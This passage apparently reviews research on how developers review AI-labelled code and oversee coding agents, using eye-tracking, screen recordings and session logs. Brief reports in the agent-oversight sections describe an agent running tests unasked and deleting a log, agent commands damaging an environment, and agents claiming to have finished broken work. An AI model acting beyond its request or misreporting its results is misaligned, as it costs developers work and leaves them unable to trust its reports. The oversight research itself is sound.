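Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 60 pull requests to 37 students in a brain scanner. The pull requests averaged 2.7 lines, and human programmers had written all of them. Before each one, the students saw a picture of the supposed author for five seconds. The picture showed a man, a woman, or a computer avatar that stood for a repair tool. The students then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change.

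The students accepted 78.0% of the pull requests with a machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's picture and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept changes from machines. But with roughly 570 reviews per label, the 1.7-point gap between the machine label and the man's picture could easily be due to chance. Most of the apparent gap between machines and people comes from the high acceptance rate for pull requests with a woman's picture.

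Reading time shows the same pattern. Students took 21.7 seconds on average whether the label named a machine or a man, and 20.8 seconds when it named a woman. The 25-second limit left little time to read longer, so the study could easily have missed a label's effect on how carefully people read. Among the 24 students with usable gaze recordings, the label had no significant effect on the number of fixations, total fixation time or saccade length.

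The students expressed much stronger opinions about the machine's changes than their behaviour suggested. In a questionnaire afterwards, Huang and colleagues counted 23 remarks that the machine's changes were worse and eight that they were better.

### Seven segments with and without an AI label

Most of the eye-tracking evidence on labels for language-model code comes from *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026). Its 32 participants were practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries, with an average of seven years of experience. Twenty were software developers, and the others included testers, data scientists and game developers.

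Each participant reviewed four Python files, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes for each. The files averaged 77 lines and came from two popular open-source projects, Requests and Home Assistant. Khojah and colleagues used versions from before October 2021 to make sure people had written the code. They shortened the files and added faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, and code smells (signs of poor design, such as code that has no effect). Participants had no tests to run or read.

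The researchers chose seven segments of 2 to 25 lines within the files. Each segment appeared with an AI label for 16 participants and without one for the other 16. Every participant reviewed two files with labels and two without, in one of eight orders.

The label was a block of comments above the segment. It named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave its version number, the date and time of generation, and the prompt. The editor also highlighted the block and the code below it. Participants were to imagine working at a company that allowed this tool only if developers labelled its output, so code without a label would have looked human-written.

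An eye tracker sampled gaze 60 times a second, and the CodeGRITS plugin matched the gaze to the code. Khojah and colleagues then compared total fixation time and saccade length within each segment. They report that the label increased fixation time but did not change saccade length.

### From 0.33 to 39% more fixation time

The paper reports the label's effect on fixation time as a coefficient of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.56. Given the model and the data, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Converting the coefficient to seconds requires knowing how the model works.

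Fixation times can't be negative, and a few slow readers produce very long ones. The gamma distribution has this lopsided shape. Two numbers define it, a shape α and a rate β, and its mean is α divided by β. Khojah and colleagues let α depend on the conditions of each review:

log α = baseline + reader + segment + label + (label × segment) + order effects

The "reader" term accounts for differences in readers' general speed, and the order effects account for tiredness, practice and earlier exposure to labels. Because the label acts on the logarithm of α, adding 0.33 multiplies α by e^0.33, or 1.39. The rate β stays the same, so the mean fixation time is also multiplied by 1.39.

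| | Coefficient | Multiplier | Change in fixation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of interval | 0.09 | 1.09 | +9% |
| Estimate | 0.33 | 1.39 | +39% |
| Upper end of interval | 0.56 | 1.75 | +75% |

The label probably did make people look longer, then, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The label's effect also varies by segment, so the 39% does not apply to all of them. The model includes an interaction term, "label × segment", which gives each segment its own adjustment. The multiplier for a segment is e raised to the sum of 0.33 and that adjustment. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers spent about 15 seconds on a six-line segment without the label and 5 seconds more with it (a 33% increase). On a 25-line segment, they spent about 25 seconds without the label and 15 seconds more with it (a 60% increase). Working backwards from these times, the adjustments would be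 about −0.04 and +0.14. For segments that people read quickly, the difference was negligible.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that an AI label adds more time to a review as the code gets more complex. Some of this increase would occur even if readers reacted equally strongly to the label in all code, because complex code takes longer to read. A uniform 39% increase would add 2 seconds to a five-second reading and 10 seconds to a 25-second one. Only a rising percentage would show that readers react more strongly to the label in complex code. The rise from 33% to 60% suggests that they do, but it compares only two segments, and the intervals for single segments are wide.

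The interviews suggest why complexity might matter. One game developer said that a person who writes strangely complex code probably has a reason, but that the same complexity in an AI's function would immediately look odd. Other participants said that language models make more mistakes as the code gets longer.

### How reviewers used the prompt

Fourteen of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt in the label. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. Seven treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code, and two did both.

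One label, above a function that converts temperatures from Celsius to Kelvin, contains the prompt "Write conversion formula in python for interval celsius to kelvin". The word "interval" matters because a difference of ten degrees Celsius is also a difference of ten kelvins, while a temperature of ten degrees Celsius is 283.15 kelvins. A reviewer who treats the prompt as a requirement would check that the function handles intervals, and might ask whether the author wanted it to convert ordinary temperatures at all. If the reviewer treats the prompt as documentation instead, they would use it to learn what the code is for before reading the code.

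The group that used the prompt as a requirement looked back and forth between prompt and code, much as Tang and colleagues' participants switched between code and comments. The group that used it as documentation usually read the prompt first and then stayed on the code.

Both habits could help a reviewer, but each has a likely weakness. Comparing code with its prompt can expose a misunderstanding between the developer and the AI, but not a fault in something the prompt leaves out. The Celsius function also checks again for a case it has already handled, which a comparison with the prompt would not reveal. Reading the prompt first may lead a reviewer to see what the prompt describes, even where the code differs. Khojah and colleagues did not test either possibility.

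Twenty participants said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 changed what they looked for, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected the logic to be sound and paid more attention to readability and consistency with the rest of the code. Those who trusted it less focused on the logic, and one developer said that an AI's mistakes can get past tests and automatic style checks.

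Developers who trusted AI-written code more did not necessarily spend less time looking at it. One test manager trusted it more than human code and said they paid it little attention, but their gaze recording shows they spent more time on the segments labelled as AI-written.

### Does saccade length measure thoroughness?

Khojah and colleagues base the "same scrutiny" in their paper's title on saccade length, reasoning that careful readers make short jumps from word to word while skimmers make longer ones. The label's effect on saccade length was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, which corresponds to a change of between −7% and +11%. In most segments, the average saccade was between 85 and 110 pixels long with or without the label. In the two shortest segments, the averages with and without the label differed by 20 to 25 pixels, about the length of one word, but in opposite directions.

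If saccade length is a good measure of thoroughness, these numbers rule out a large change. But researchers don't agree on what it measures. Bertram and colleagues took shorter saccades as a sign of random, inefficient searching, so they expected them from readers with low trust. Huang and colleagues took longer saccades as a sign that something meaningful had drawn the eye from a distance. Short saccades could therefore indicate careful or disorganised reading, depending on the interpretation.

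An average length also leaves out how much of the code someone read and how often. The invented readers below all look at the same 25-line segment.

| Reader | Lines read | Fixation time | Average saccade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything once | 25 | 25 s | 95 pixels |
| Reads everything, then rereads the difficult part | 25 | 40 s | 95 pixels |
| Reads the first ten lines and approves | 10 | 10 s | 95 pixels |

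The second reader checks the code most thoroughly and the third hardly checks it, but saccade length can't distinguish them. Fixation time distinguishes them better, and it rose in the experiment. At the pace that Su and colleagues used, reading the 25-line segment would take 40 to 68 seconds, assuming eight tokens per line. Reviewers who saw the segment without a label fixated on it for about 25 seconds, which is too short for one full reading at that pace. Those who saw the label fixated on it for about 40 seconds, which is just long enough. Experienced developers can read faster and skip what they recognise, so these times don't prove that the label made reviewers read code they would otherwise have skimmed, but they do cast doubt on the description "same scrutiny".

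Screen layout also affects saccade length. Khojah and colleagues point out that Bertram and colleagues also measured saccades of about 100 pixels, but the two studies used screens with different resolutions. In the brain-scanner study, which used large type and showed the author's picture on the same screen as the code, saccades averaged 561 pixels for men and 755 for women.

A better test would record what share of the lines each reviewer looked at, how often they returned to those lines, and whether they looked up the functions the code calls. The recordings contain some of this. For example, one developer spent about two minutes on the first labelled segment of a file and returned to the second near the end of the session. Khojah and colleagues present such cases as examples and found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished reviewers who changed their criteria from those who didn't.

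### What else the label added

The label identified the code as AI-written, but it also showed a prompt, added several lines of text and highlighted the segment. Any of these could make readers look longer.

The label added five seconds to the fixation time for the six-line segment. Reading the prompt once could account for nearly all of that increase, if fixations on the label counted as fixations on the segment. The prompt has 14 words and the whole block about 28, so at the usual speed of silent reading, the prompt takes three to five seconds and the block six to ten.

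Khojah and colleagues do not state whether they counted looks at the prompt as looks at the code. Their line counts suggest that they did not, because the Celsius function has five lines only if the comments above it are left out. Their gaze plots also show the prompt and the code in separate colours. Even so, some looks at the prompt probably ended up in the code's total, because the prompt sits directly above the first line of code and a laboratory eye tracker can be off by a line or two.

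The results for short segments are better evidence that reading the label isn't the main cause. The difference for the two-line segment was negligible. Every label had a similar block of text, so if the measurements had included the time spent reading it, that time should have added several seconds to the two-line segment as well, where it would have stood out far more than on 25 lines.

The prompt could still have indirectly increased the time reviewers spent looking at the code, because going back and forth between the two means looking at the code more often. A task description written by a human might have the same effect. Highlighting also draws attention, and in an experiment it may suggest that the researchers care about the highlighted part. To separate these influences, a study would need a third version of each segment, with the same highlighting and a comment of the same length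 attributed to a human.

It is also unclear whether reviewers spent longer on the whole file or took the extra time from the code around the label, because Khojah and colleagues analysed fixation time only for the seven segments. If a company labels AI-written code and its reviewers take time from the unlabelled code, that code gets a weaker check.

The experiment by Bertram and colleagues makes such a shift plausible, because their students spent equal time on both kinds of fix but divided it differently between code and tests. Khojah and colleagues' participants had no tests, so they could apply any extra caution only to the code.

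### Longer looks at faults that nobody scored

Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the reviews realistic, but they did not score whether participants found them, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. This kept the study focused on gaze, but it means we don't know whether the extra time was useful. A reviewer who looked at the 25-line segment for 15 seconds longer may have found a fault, puzzled over correct code, or compared the code with the prompt and learned nothing.

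The participants wrote comments and decided whether to approve each file, ask for changes or only comment. The paper doesn't compare these comments or decisions by label. A researcher could compare the comments with the list of planted faults, although reviewers who expect no assessment may not write down everything they notice.

Without such a comparison, the extra time could be a benefit or a drawback. Khojah and colleagues lean towards drawback and call it a "time tax". If the label helped reviewers catch faults they would otherwise have missed, it would be well worth the 15 seconds.

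### Labels that have nothing to do with AI

Labels that don't mention AI can also lengthen reading. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi and colleagues gave 37 students six bug fixes for jFreeChart, in a design close to that of Bertram and colleagues. They varied the bug's priority (high or low) and the author (a senior developer at $100 an hour or a junior one at $40).

| | High priority | Low priority | Senior author | Junior author |
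|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 449 s | 406 s | 429 s | 420 s |
| Total fixation time | 271 s | 236 s | 257 s | 252 s |
| Acceptance rate | 56% | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 63% | 68% | 65% |

Students fixated on high-priority fixes 15% longer. The differences in both time measures were statistically significant, but the differences in acceptance and correct decisions were not. The author's seniority made no clear difference to any of these four measures, but students gave a larger share of their attention to the relevant methods when the author was senior.

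The paper also mentions a comparison between help from a peer and help from Copilot. According to one figure caption, participants put more visual effort into program output and error messages with Copilot. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison and doesn't discuss it in the results, so it can't count as evidence about AI. The study does show that a note saying "high priority" can make people look longer, which makes it harder to attribute the longer looks in Khojah and colleagues' experiment to AI alone.

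### Longer looks, similar decisions

The eye-tracking studies consistently find that a label can change where or how long people look, but those that examined decisions found little change in them. Larger experiments without eye trackers mostly also find little effect on decisions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft software engineers review the same four pieces of code in late 2025. With each piece, reviewers saw the author's rank and a short message stating whether the author had used AI.

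The AI notice had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments reviewers left. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06. However, engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it came from a junior author. The students in Yabesi and colleagues' study showed no such bias in their ratings, and Butler and colleagues suggest this is because professionals are more used to a hierarchy.

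Some engineers may have missed the AI notice, because nothing highlighted it. In a sample of written feedback, 12% of comments on code with the notice mentioned AI, compared with 3% on code without it. Of the engineers, 97.8% also used AI to write code themselves, so they may not have found it unusual that an author had used it. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company where reviewers did rate authors who used AI as less competent, but the lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

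A label can also affect a decision after the reading is over. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two fixes, both written by language models, for each of four security flaws. After participants chose the fix they thought was better, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two and let them choose again. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and some of those said its origin was the reason.

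Developers expect to be much stricter with AI code than these experiments suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% said they initially trust an AI's pull requests less than a person's. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI's pull request, while 19% would block a person's. The survey asked about both kinds side by side, which can lead people to report a difference. Real AI pull requests also raise problems that a label on identical code can't reproduce. For example, 29% of respondents would pause their review of an AI's change if its ownership were unclear, compared with 15% for a person's change.

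*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, comes closest to filling the gap left by Khojah and colleagues. In this experiment, 385 developers accepted or rejected small revisions, some correct and some wrong, that were labelled as human or AI work. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

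## What developers look at while a coding agent works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add account deletion to a website. Eight minutes later, the agent has added a button to the settings page, written a server function that removes accounts, changed two database files and written three tests. A panel in the editor showed each search, edit and command as it happened, and now shows a summary and a report that all tests pass. The developer can check the work in several places, but none of them shows all of it.

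| What the developer can look at | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stream of actions | A wrong turn, or a risky command | Whether the finished code is right |
| Summary | What the agent was trying to do | Mistakes the agent did not detect |
| Diff | The changed lines | Unchanged code that the new lines depend on |
| Test report | Failures in the cases tested | All other cases |
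| Running application | What a user would see | Faults in cases nobody tries |

Alakmeh and colleagues could describe attention to inline suggestions with an average look of about 0.9 seconds because each suggestion was a piece of text in one place. An agent's change has no comparable unit. One developer might watch the agent's actions for eight minutes and skip the diff, while another skips the actions and reads the diff for eight minutes. Their looking time per file would be the same, although only the second read the finished change. A developer who checked the change by trying the new button, without reading any code, would have a looking time of zero.

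Some of an agent's actions never appear in the diff. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests without being asked, which deleted the log. Another developer had to abandon a task after the agent's commands damaged the programming environment. Agents' summaries can also mislead. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

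How long a developer can watch an agent work depends on the task. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) usually gave agents small tasks when working on a company's production software, and one said a typical run took a few dozen seconds to a minute. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes occurred with prototypes and among advanced users.

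### Fourteen activities in a screen recording

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) give the most detailed breakdown of how developers spend their time with an agent. They recorded the screens of ten professional developers in March 2026 as the developers used GitHub Copilot as an agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developers had an average of 6.5 years of experience and used AI coding assistants daily. None had seen the codebase before, a web application for golf competitions with about 67,000 lines in 363 files.

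Participants had up to two hours and 15 minutes to build a form for creating tournaments, in six tasks with 136 automated tests. They could run the tests whenever they liked but couldn't see the test code, and they had to pass every test for one task before starting the next.

The researchers assigned every moment of each recording to one of 14 activities. Seven of them involve looking at the agent's work or its results.

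| Activity | What the developer is doing |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the agent | Watching it read files, edit or run commands |
| Viewing a response | Reading Copilot's reply or a preview of an edit |
| Reviewing output | Inspecting changes before accepting or rejecting them |
| Viewing code | Browsing, searching or reading source files |
| Viewing the application | Inspecting the running program or its database |
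| Viewing developer tools | Inspecting the browser's error messages, network traffic or page structure |
| Testing on the command line | Running tests by hand or inspecting them |

The other seven are reading the task, consulting the web, writing prompts, writing code, configuring the agent, talking to the experimenter and being idle. Two researchers independently coded 20% of the video, and their agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They counted momentary actions, such as rejecting a diff or stopping the agent, separately.

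After each task, participants explained how they had worked with Copilot (up to three points) and how their solution worked (up to four points). Three language models graded the answers, comparing the explanation of the solution with the code the participant had produced. The understanding score is the total for the first two tasks, with a maximum of 14. Qiao and colleagues split the group at the median twice, once by tests passed and once by understanding score.

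| Group | Developers | Tests passed | Understanding | Monitoring the agent | Viewing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tests, high understanding | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Many tests, low understanding | 1 | 112 | 0 | 11.7% | Rarely |
| Few tests, high understanding | 1 | 31 | 10 | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| Few tests, low understanding | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% | 7.7% |

Across all ten developers, monitoring took about 19% of the time and viewing code about 4%. In a full session, that would be 26 minutes watching the agent and five or six minutes in the source files. The 4% excludes generated code that developers saw in diffs, which counted as reviewing output, and in edits that appeared during monitoring.

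The four developers who did well on both measures inspected the running application more than any other group. Those who did poorly on both spent the most time reviewing the agent's output. Developers with high and low understanding differed by no more than 4.8 percentage points in the share of session time they spent on each of the four ways of checking the work themselves (command-line tests, the application, developer tools and output review). But those with low understanding asked the agent to check its own work more often, in 21.9% of prompts compared with 15.2%.

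### Does watching the agent help people understand the code?

Developers with high understanding spent about 27% of their time monitoring the agent, compared with about 11% for the others. Watching could plausibly improve understanding, since the stream shows which files the agent opens and in what order it connects them. Developers who already understand the plan may also watch more because they find the stream easier to follow.

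A sample of ten people is too small to settle this, and two of them account for about half of the gap. They monitored for 39.6% and 38.0% of the session. Without them, the other three developers with high understanding averaged about 20%, and the gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to eight. "Low understanding" is also relative, since four of the five people in that group averaged 8.5 points, not far below the cut-off of 10. The fifth scored zero.

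The two developers whose results diverged also did different work. The first two tasks have 38 tests in total, so the developer who passed 31 did not finish the second task. The developer who passed 112 completed exactly four tasks. Understanding scores cover only the first two tasks, so this developer's time shares include a lot of work that the score does not measure.

The published percentages are consistent with the two developers having sent 31 and 61 prompts. If both sessions ran to the time limit, the slower developer watched the agent for about 99 seconds per prompt and the faster one for about 16. Part of that difference may be due to how long the agent ran after each request rather than how long each developer chose to watch, and the share of session time doesn't distinguish between the two.

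The faster developer apparently passed the tests without understanding the code. They asked the agent to verify its work in 29.5% of their prompts and rarely reviewed its output themselves. When asked about the solution, they said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files."

Time spent viewing code is even harder to interpret. The group that viewed it most scored lower on both measures, but one person did most of that viewing, and developers may look at source files because they are stuck. Qiao and colleagues therefore treat viewing time only as a record of how developers spent their time and draw no conclusion about why they viewed the code.

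They also warn that open windows, scrolling and cursor movements do not prove attention. A developer can leave the agent's panel open while looking elsewhere, or read a file without touching the mouse. Monitoring time may therefore overstate attention to the agent, and code-viewing time may understate reading. Both errors would make the gap between 19% and 4% look larger than it is.

### How many minutes go into review?

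METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected a larger set of recordings. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. They randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer than when it was forbidden.

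The team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and kept 74 recordings (84 hours) for analysis. In the 44 recordings where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. The average recording lasted 68 minutes, so that is roughly six minutes of review and clean-up and under three minutes of waiting.

The difference between the 4% for waiting in METR's study and the 19% for monitoring in Qiao and colleagues' study could reflect a change between early 2025 and March 2026, as agents took on longer tasks, but the studies also differ in many other ways. METR's developers knew their projects well and could work without AI, which they did in 16.4% of the recordings. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the tasks where they could use AI, and its chat in 48%. One developer said they never waited more than about 20 seconds.

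METR's labels also miss short looks at generated code. They have a resolution of about ten seconds, and METR told labellers to treat mixed reading and writing as writing unless the developer read for more than about 30 seconds. A string of one-second glances would therefore not be counted as reading. Labellers also had a separate label for reading existing code, so if a developer accepted a change and returned to it later, that reading could easily fall outside the 9%.

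In the exit survey, 75% of the developers said they typically read every line of the AI-generated code they used. The recordings are consistent with this. At the comfortable pace that Su and colleagues used, a developer could read about 135 to 230 lines of eight tokens each in six minutes, if they spent none of that time cleaning up the code. That is enough for a small change but not a large one. However, the same developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, so their reports about their own work call for some caution.

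*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot, an older kind of assistant, with the coding agent OpenHands, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used Copilot worked on a different task with each. They solved 25% of the Copilot tasks and 60% of the agent tasks. Successful participants spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent.

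For the agent, Chen and colleagues calculated developers' "own time" by adding up the intervals between the agent's last action and its first action after the next message. These intervals include reading the result, thinking, typing and any distraction, but exclude time spent watching the agent run. Including the agent's running time brings the total to 27.9 minutes. The comparison includes only five successful participants with Copilot and 12 with the agent.

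The researchers suspect that checking takes more effort with agents than it did in *Reading Between the Lines*, where programmers spent 22.4% of session time on verification, but they could not measure it separately. Their logs show participants asking the agent for help with checking. One told it to run the code, and another asked which folder contained the changes. One participant had not expected ten new files with more than 1,000 lines each. Eleven of the 20 participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's.

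### From the live stream to the diff

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues (reported bugs or requested features) in projects the developers had contributed to. The study also recorded what developers looked at after each response. Over 269 prompts, participants followed the agent live 84% of the time, rising to 95% when its response included code changes.

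| Examined after a response with code changes | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Diff only | 44% |
| Diff and the agent's explanation | 23% |
| Explanation only | 8% |
| Neither | 25% |

Participants therefore left about a third of the diffs unexamined, at least until the next prompt. They may have seen the edits arrive, or seen enough to know that the change was wrong and needed another attempt, so skipping the diff wasn't necessarily careless. In just over half of their prompts for code changes, participants asked the agent to refine earlier changes, so many of the diffs were only intermediate versions.

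Following the agent live also gave participants information that the diff lacks. One participant noticed that a test command was taking unusually long and concluded from experience that the tests were failing. Participants stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as edits or commands, but in 9% of shorter ones. Several said they felt uneasy when they could no longer track what the agent was changing.

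The 84% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. The researchers' category covers both following the agent's steps and waiting for it to finish. Participants were on a video call with a researcher, thinking aloud, and most had never used Cursor. Some avoided editing the code while the agent worked because doing so caused problems, such as a duplicated fix. Thinking aloud would have distorted the timings, so Kumar and colleagues did not analyse how long each activity lasted, and their data don't distinguish a five-second review of a diff from a five-minute one.

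### What recordings can replace

No published study appears to have tracked developers' eyes as they read an agent's changes. The closest studies use smaller pieces of code. Khojah and colleagues measured gaze on labelled segments of up to 25 lines, and Yabesi and colleagues measured it on single bug fixes. The students in the second study could scroll, edit and switch between files while the eye tracker followed them, so it is technically possible to track how someone reads a change spread over several files. Albarazi and colleagues designed GAZEAIDE to record such reading.

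Without gaze data, screen recordings can still show the order of events, such as whether a developer opened the diff or ran the program before accepting a change. Like response times, they also put an upper limit on how much code the developer could have read. A developer can't have read code that never appeared on screen, or all of a 400-line diff in 20 seconds.

A screen recording shows what was visible, but not which part of the screen the developer was looking at. In the account-deletion example, the editor might display the agent's panel, the new server function and a terminal side by side. Suppose the function deletes whichever account number it receives without checking who sent the request. An eye tracker could show whether the developer looked at that function, but not whether they noticed the missing check.

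### Reading the change or trying it out

Some developers check an agent's work without reading all of the code. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers each work with agents for 45 minutes on tasks they chose themselves, between August and October 2025. Nine carefully reviewed every change. They were working in areas they knew, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this was true of one of them. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code but tried out the interface, and one of them also used a debugger. The last participant wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

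This is the opposite of the pattern in *Grounded Copilot*, where programmers read suggestions most closely when they were unsure how to proceed. The difference may arise because an agent can produce a working program for the developer to try, even when the task is unfamiliar to them. But there were only three such developers, so the difference could easily reflect personal habit.

Developers who read every change also kept the changes small. The longest plans had about 70 steps, but the developers who made them never had the agent carry out more than six at once, and the median across participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. Huang and colleagues observed and questioned the developers as they worked, which may have made them more thorough than usual.

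Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) found in *Vibe-GUIDE* that developers can produce code that passes its tests while understanding little of it. Sixteen developers used an agent to extend Python-Markdown, a library that turns plain text into web pages. Each of the three tasks had between 31 and 64 tests and a 15-minute limit, and all 48 attempts passed. Participants then answered questions about the features they had just built. Their median score was about six points out of 16, although they could still look at the code and those who finished early had been told to spend the remaining time inspecting it.

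Half of the participants had an interactive map of the project that highlighted the parts the agent had changed. Their median score was 6.0, compared with 5.5 for the others. All eight map users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, though none would have let the agent change a personal project unconditionally. The visible tests probably made checking seem unnecessary. A language model graded the answers and no person checked its grades, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such low scores.

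Trying out a change is enough when its effects are easy to see, a failure would do little harm, and nobody has to build on the code, as with a demo prototype or a fix for a misplaced button. In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants resolved all five bugs that affected just the user interface, but only five of the 13 others. Interface bugs may be easier to fix, but developers can also see at once whether a fix worked.

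Account deletion doesn't meet these conditions. Clicking the new button shows only that the normal case works, but a developer who reads the server function has a good chance of noticing that one user can delete another's account. The agent's three tests may not help, because an agent that missed the problem when writing the function could miss it again when writing the tests.

Reading the code isn't enough either, because code can look correct even when a banner covers the button on small screens or the database blocks the deletion of users who have unpaid invoices. A change that deletes data or controls access therefore needs both a careful reading and a trial run that includes unusual cases.

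Reading also matters when a developer will have to maintain the code. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the participant who passed 112 tests finished the session with working software. To fix a fault that appeared later, they would have had to start by reading the code, or ask the agent and trust its answer.

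## What agent session logs show about oversight

Screen recordings of agent use cover a few dozen developers at most. Coding agents log every session, and researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these logs from ordinary work. The logs record in detail what the agent did and what the developer told it, but very little of what the developer did between messages, which is when any reading would take place.

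### What a session log contains

A session starts with a prompt, the developer's written request. The agent then makes tool calls, such as reading or editing a file or running a command, and the log stores each call and its result. A turn is one prompt plus everything the agent does until it replies.

Some tool calls need the developer's permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can only read files by default, according to the company's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. Developers can approve its other actions one at a time or switch on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent mid-turn or let it finish before sending a correction. Some logs link the session to a commit, a set of changes saved to the project's history.

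Researchers calculate several measures of oversight from these entries, with different denominators.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Sessions in which every action runs without manual approval | All sessions |
| Interruption | Turns that the user stops | All turns |
| Agent stop | Turns in which the agent stops to ask the user something | All turns |
| Pushback | Turns after which the user corrects, rejects or reports a failure | All turns |
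| Coding efficiency | Agent-written lines that reach the commit | All lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced |
| Code survival rate | Agent-written lines that reach the commit | Agent-written lines present when the agent finished |
| Validation request | Messages asking the AI to check code or results | All user messages |

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the developer commits 60 of the resulting lines. The coding efficiency is 60 out of 120, or 50%, and the code survival rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

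### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers use Entire, a tool that saves agent transcripts and links them to commits. Developers must install the tool and agree to publish their logs. The researchers' software keeps searching for new sessions, so the dataset has grown a great deal since its first release in April 2026.

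| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | About 18,000 |
| Projects | 205 | 707 |
| Tool calls | 355,000 | 2.0 million |
| Share of sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 69% |
| Coding efficiency | 44% | 59% |
| Interruptions (Claude Code only) | 3.3–6.0% of turns | 3.5–5.2% of turns |
| Pushback (Claude Code only) | 39% of turns | About 46% of turns |
| Agent stops (Claude Code only) | 1.1–2.6% of turns | 3.0–3.2% of turns |

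The rise in coding efficiency could mean that agents improved, that the mix of agents and projects changed, or that developers became less strict. Both figures are probably too high, because the dataset includes only sessions that led to a commit, which leaves out those whose output the developer abandoned completely. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

Interruptions are marked in the log, but deciding whether a prompt counts as pushback takes judgment. Baumann and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give each prompt one of four labels based on the conversation up to that point. A prompt is a "correction" if the user supplies missing information or changes direction, a "rejection" if the user refuses or undoes the work, and a "failure report" if the user says that something is broken. All other prompts are "non-pushback".

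Two people independently labelled 90 prompts as pushback or not, and agreed on 94% of them. The model matched the human label in only 79 of 100 test cases. A larger model matched it in 83% but cost too much to run on every prompt. If the model is wrong equally often in the full dataset, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from 25% to 67%, depending on whether its mistakes overcount or undercount pushback.

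The definition of pushback is also broad enough to include a developer who writes "actually, let's do X instead" after the agent did exactly what they first asked. And pushback often concerns things a developer can see without opening a file. User interface work, which is easy to judge by looking at the screen, was one of the two prompt topics with the highest pushback rate, 74%.

### Who wrote the committed code?

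Baumann and colleagues divide sessions into three modes by who wrote the committed lines. They call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of those lines. These figures are from the April release.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed lines written by the agent | None | Some, but under 99% | At least 99% |
| Share of sessions | 22.7% | 36.5% | 40.8% |
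| Coding efficiency | Not applicable | 38.2% | 59.0% |
| Security warnings introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Security warnings fixed per 1,000 added lines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

In human-only sessions, developers used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding bugs. Vibe coding became more common over the following months and made up more than half of recent sessions by September.

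Developers kept more of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions, and the researchers point out that this could reflect either better output or less scrutiny. Security warnings from a program that searches code for known risky patterns are a reason to suspect less scrutiny. Committed code from vibe coding had many more new warnings per line than code from the other modes, even though developers pushed back about as often. Frequent pushback therefore doesn't mean that anyone checked the code for security problems.

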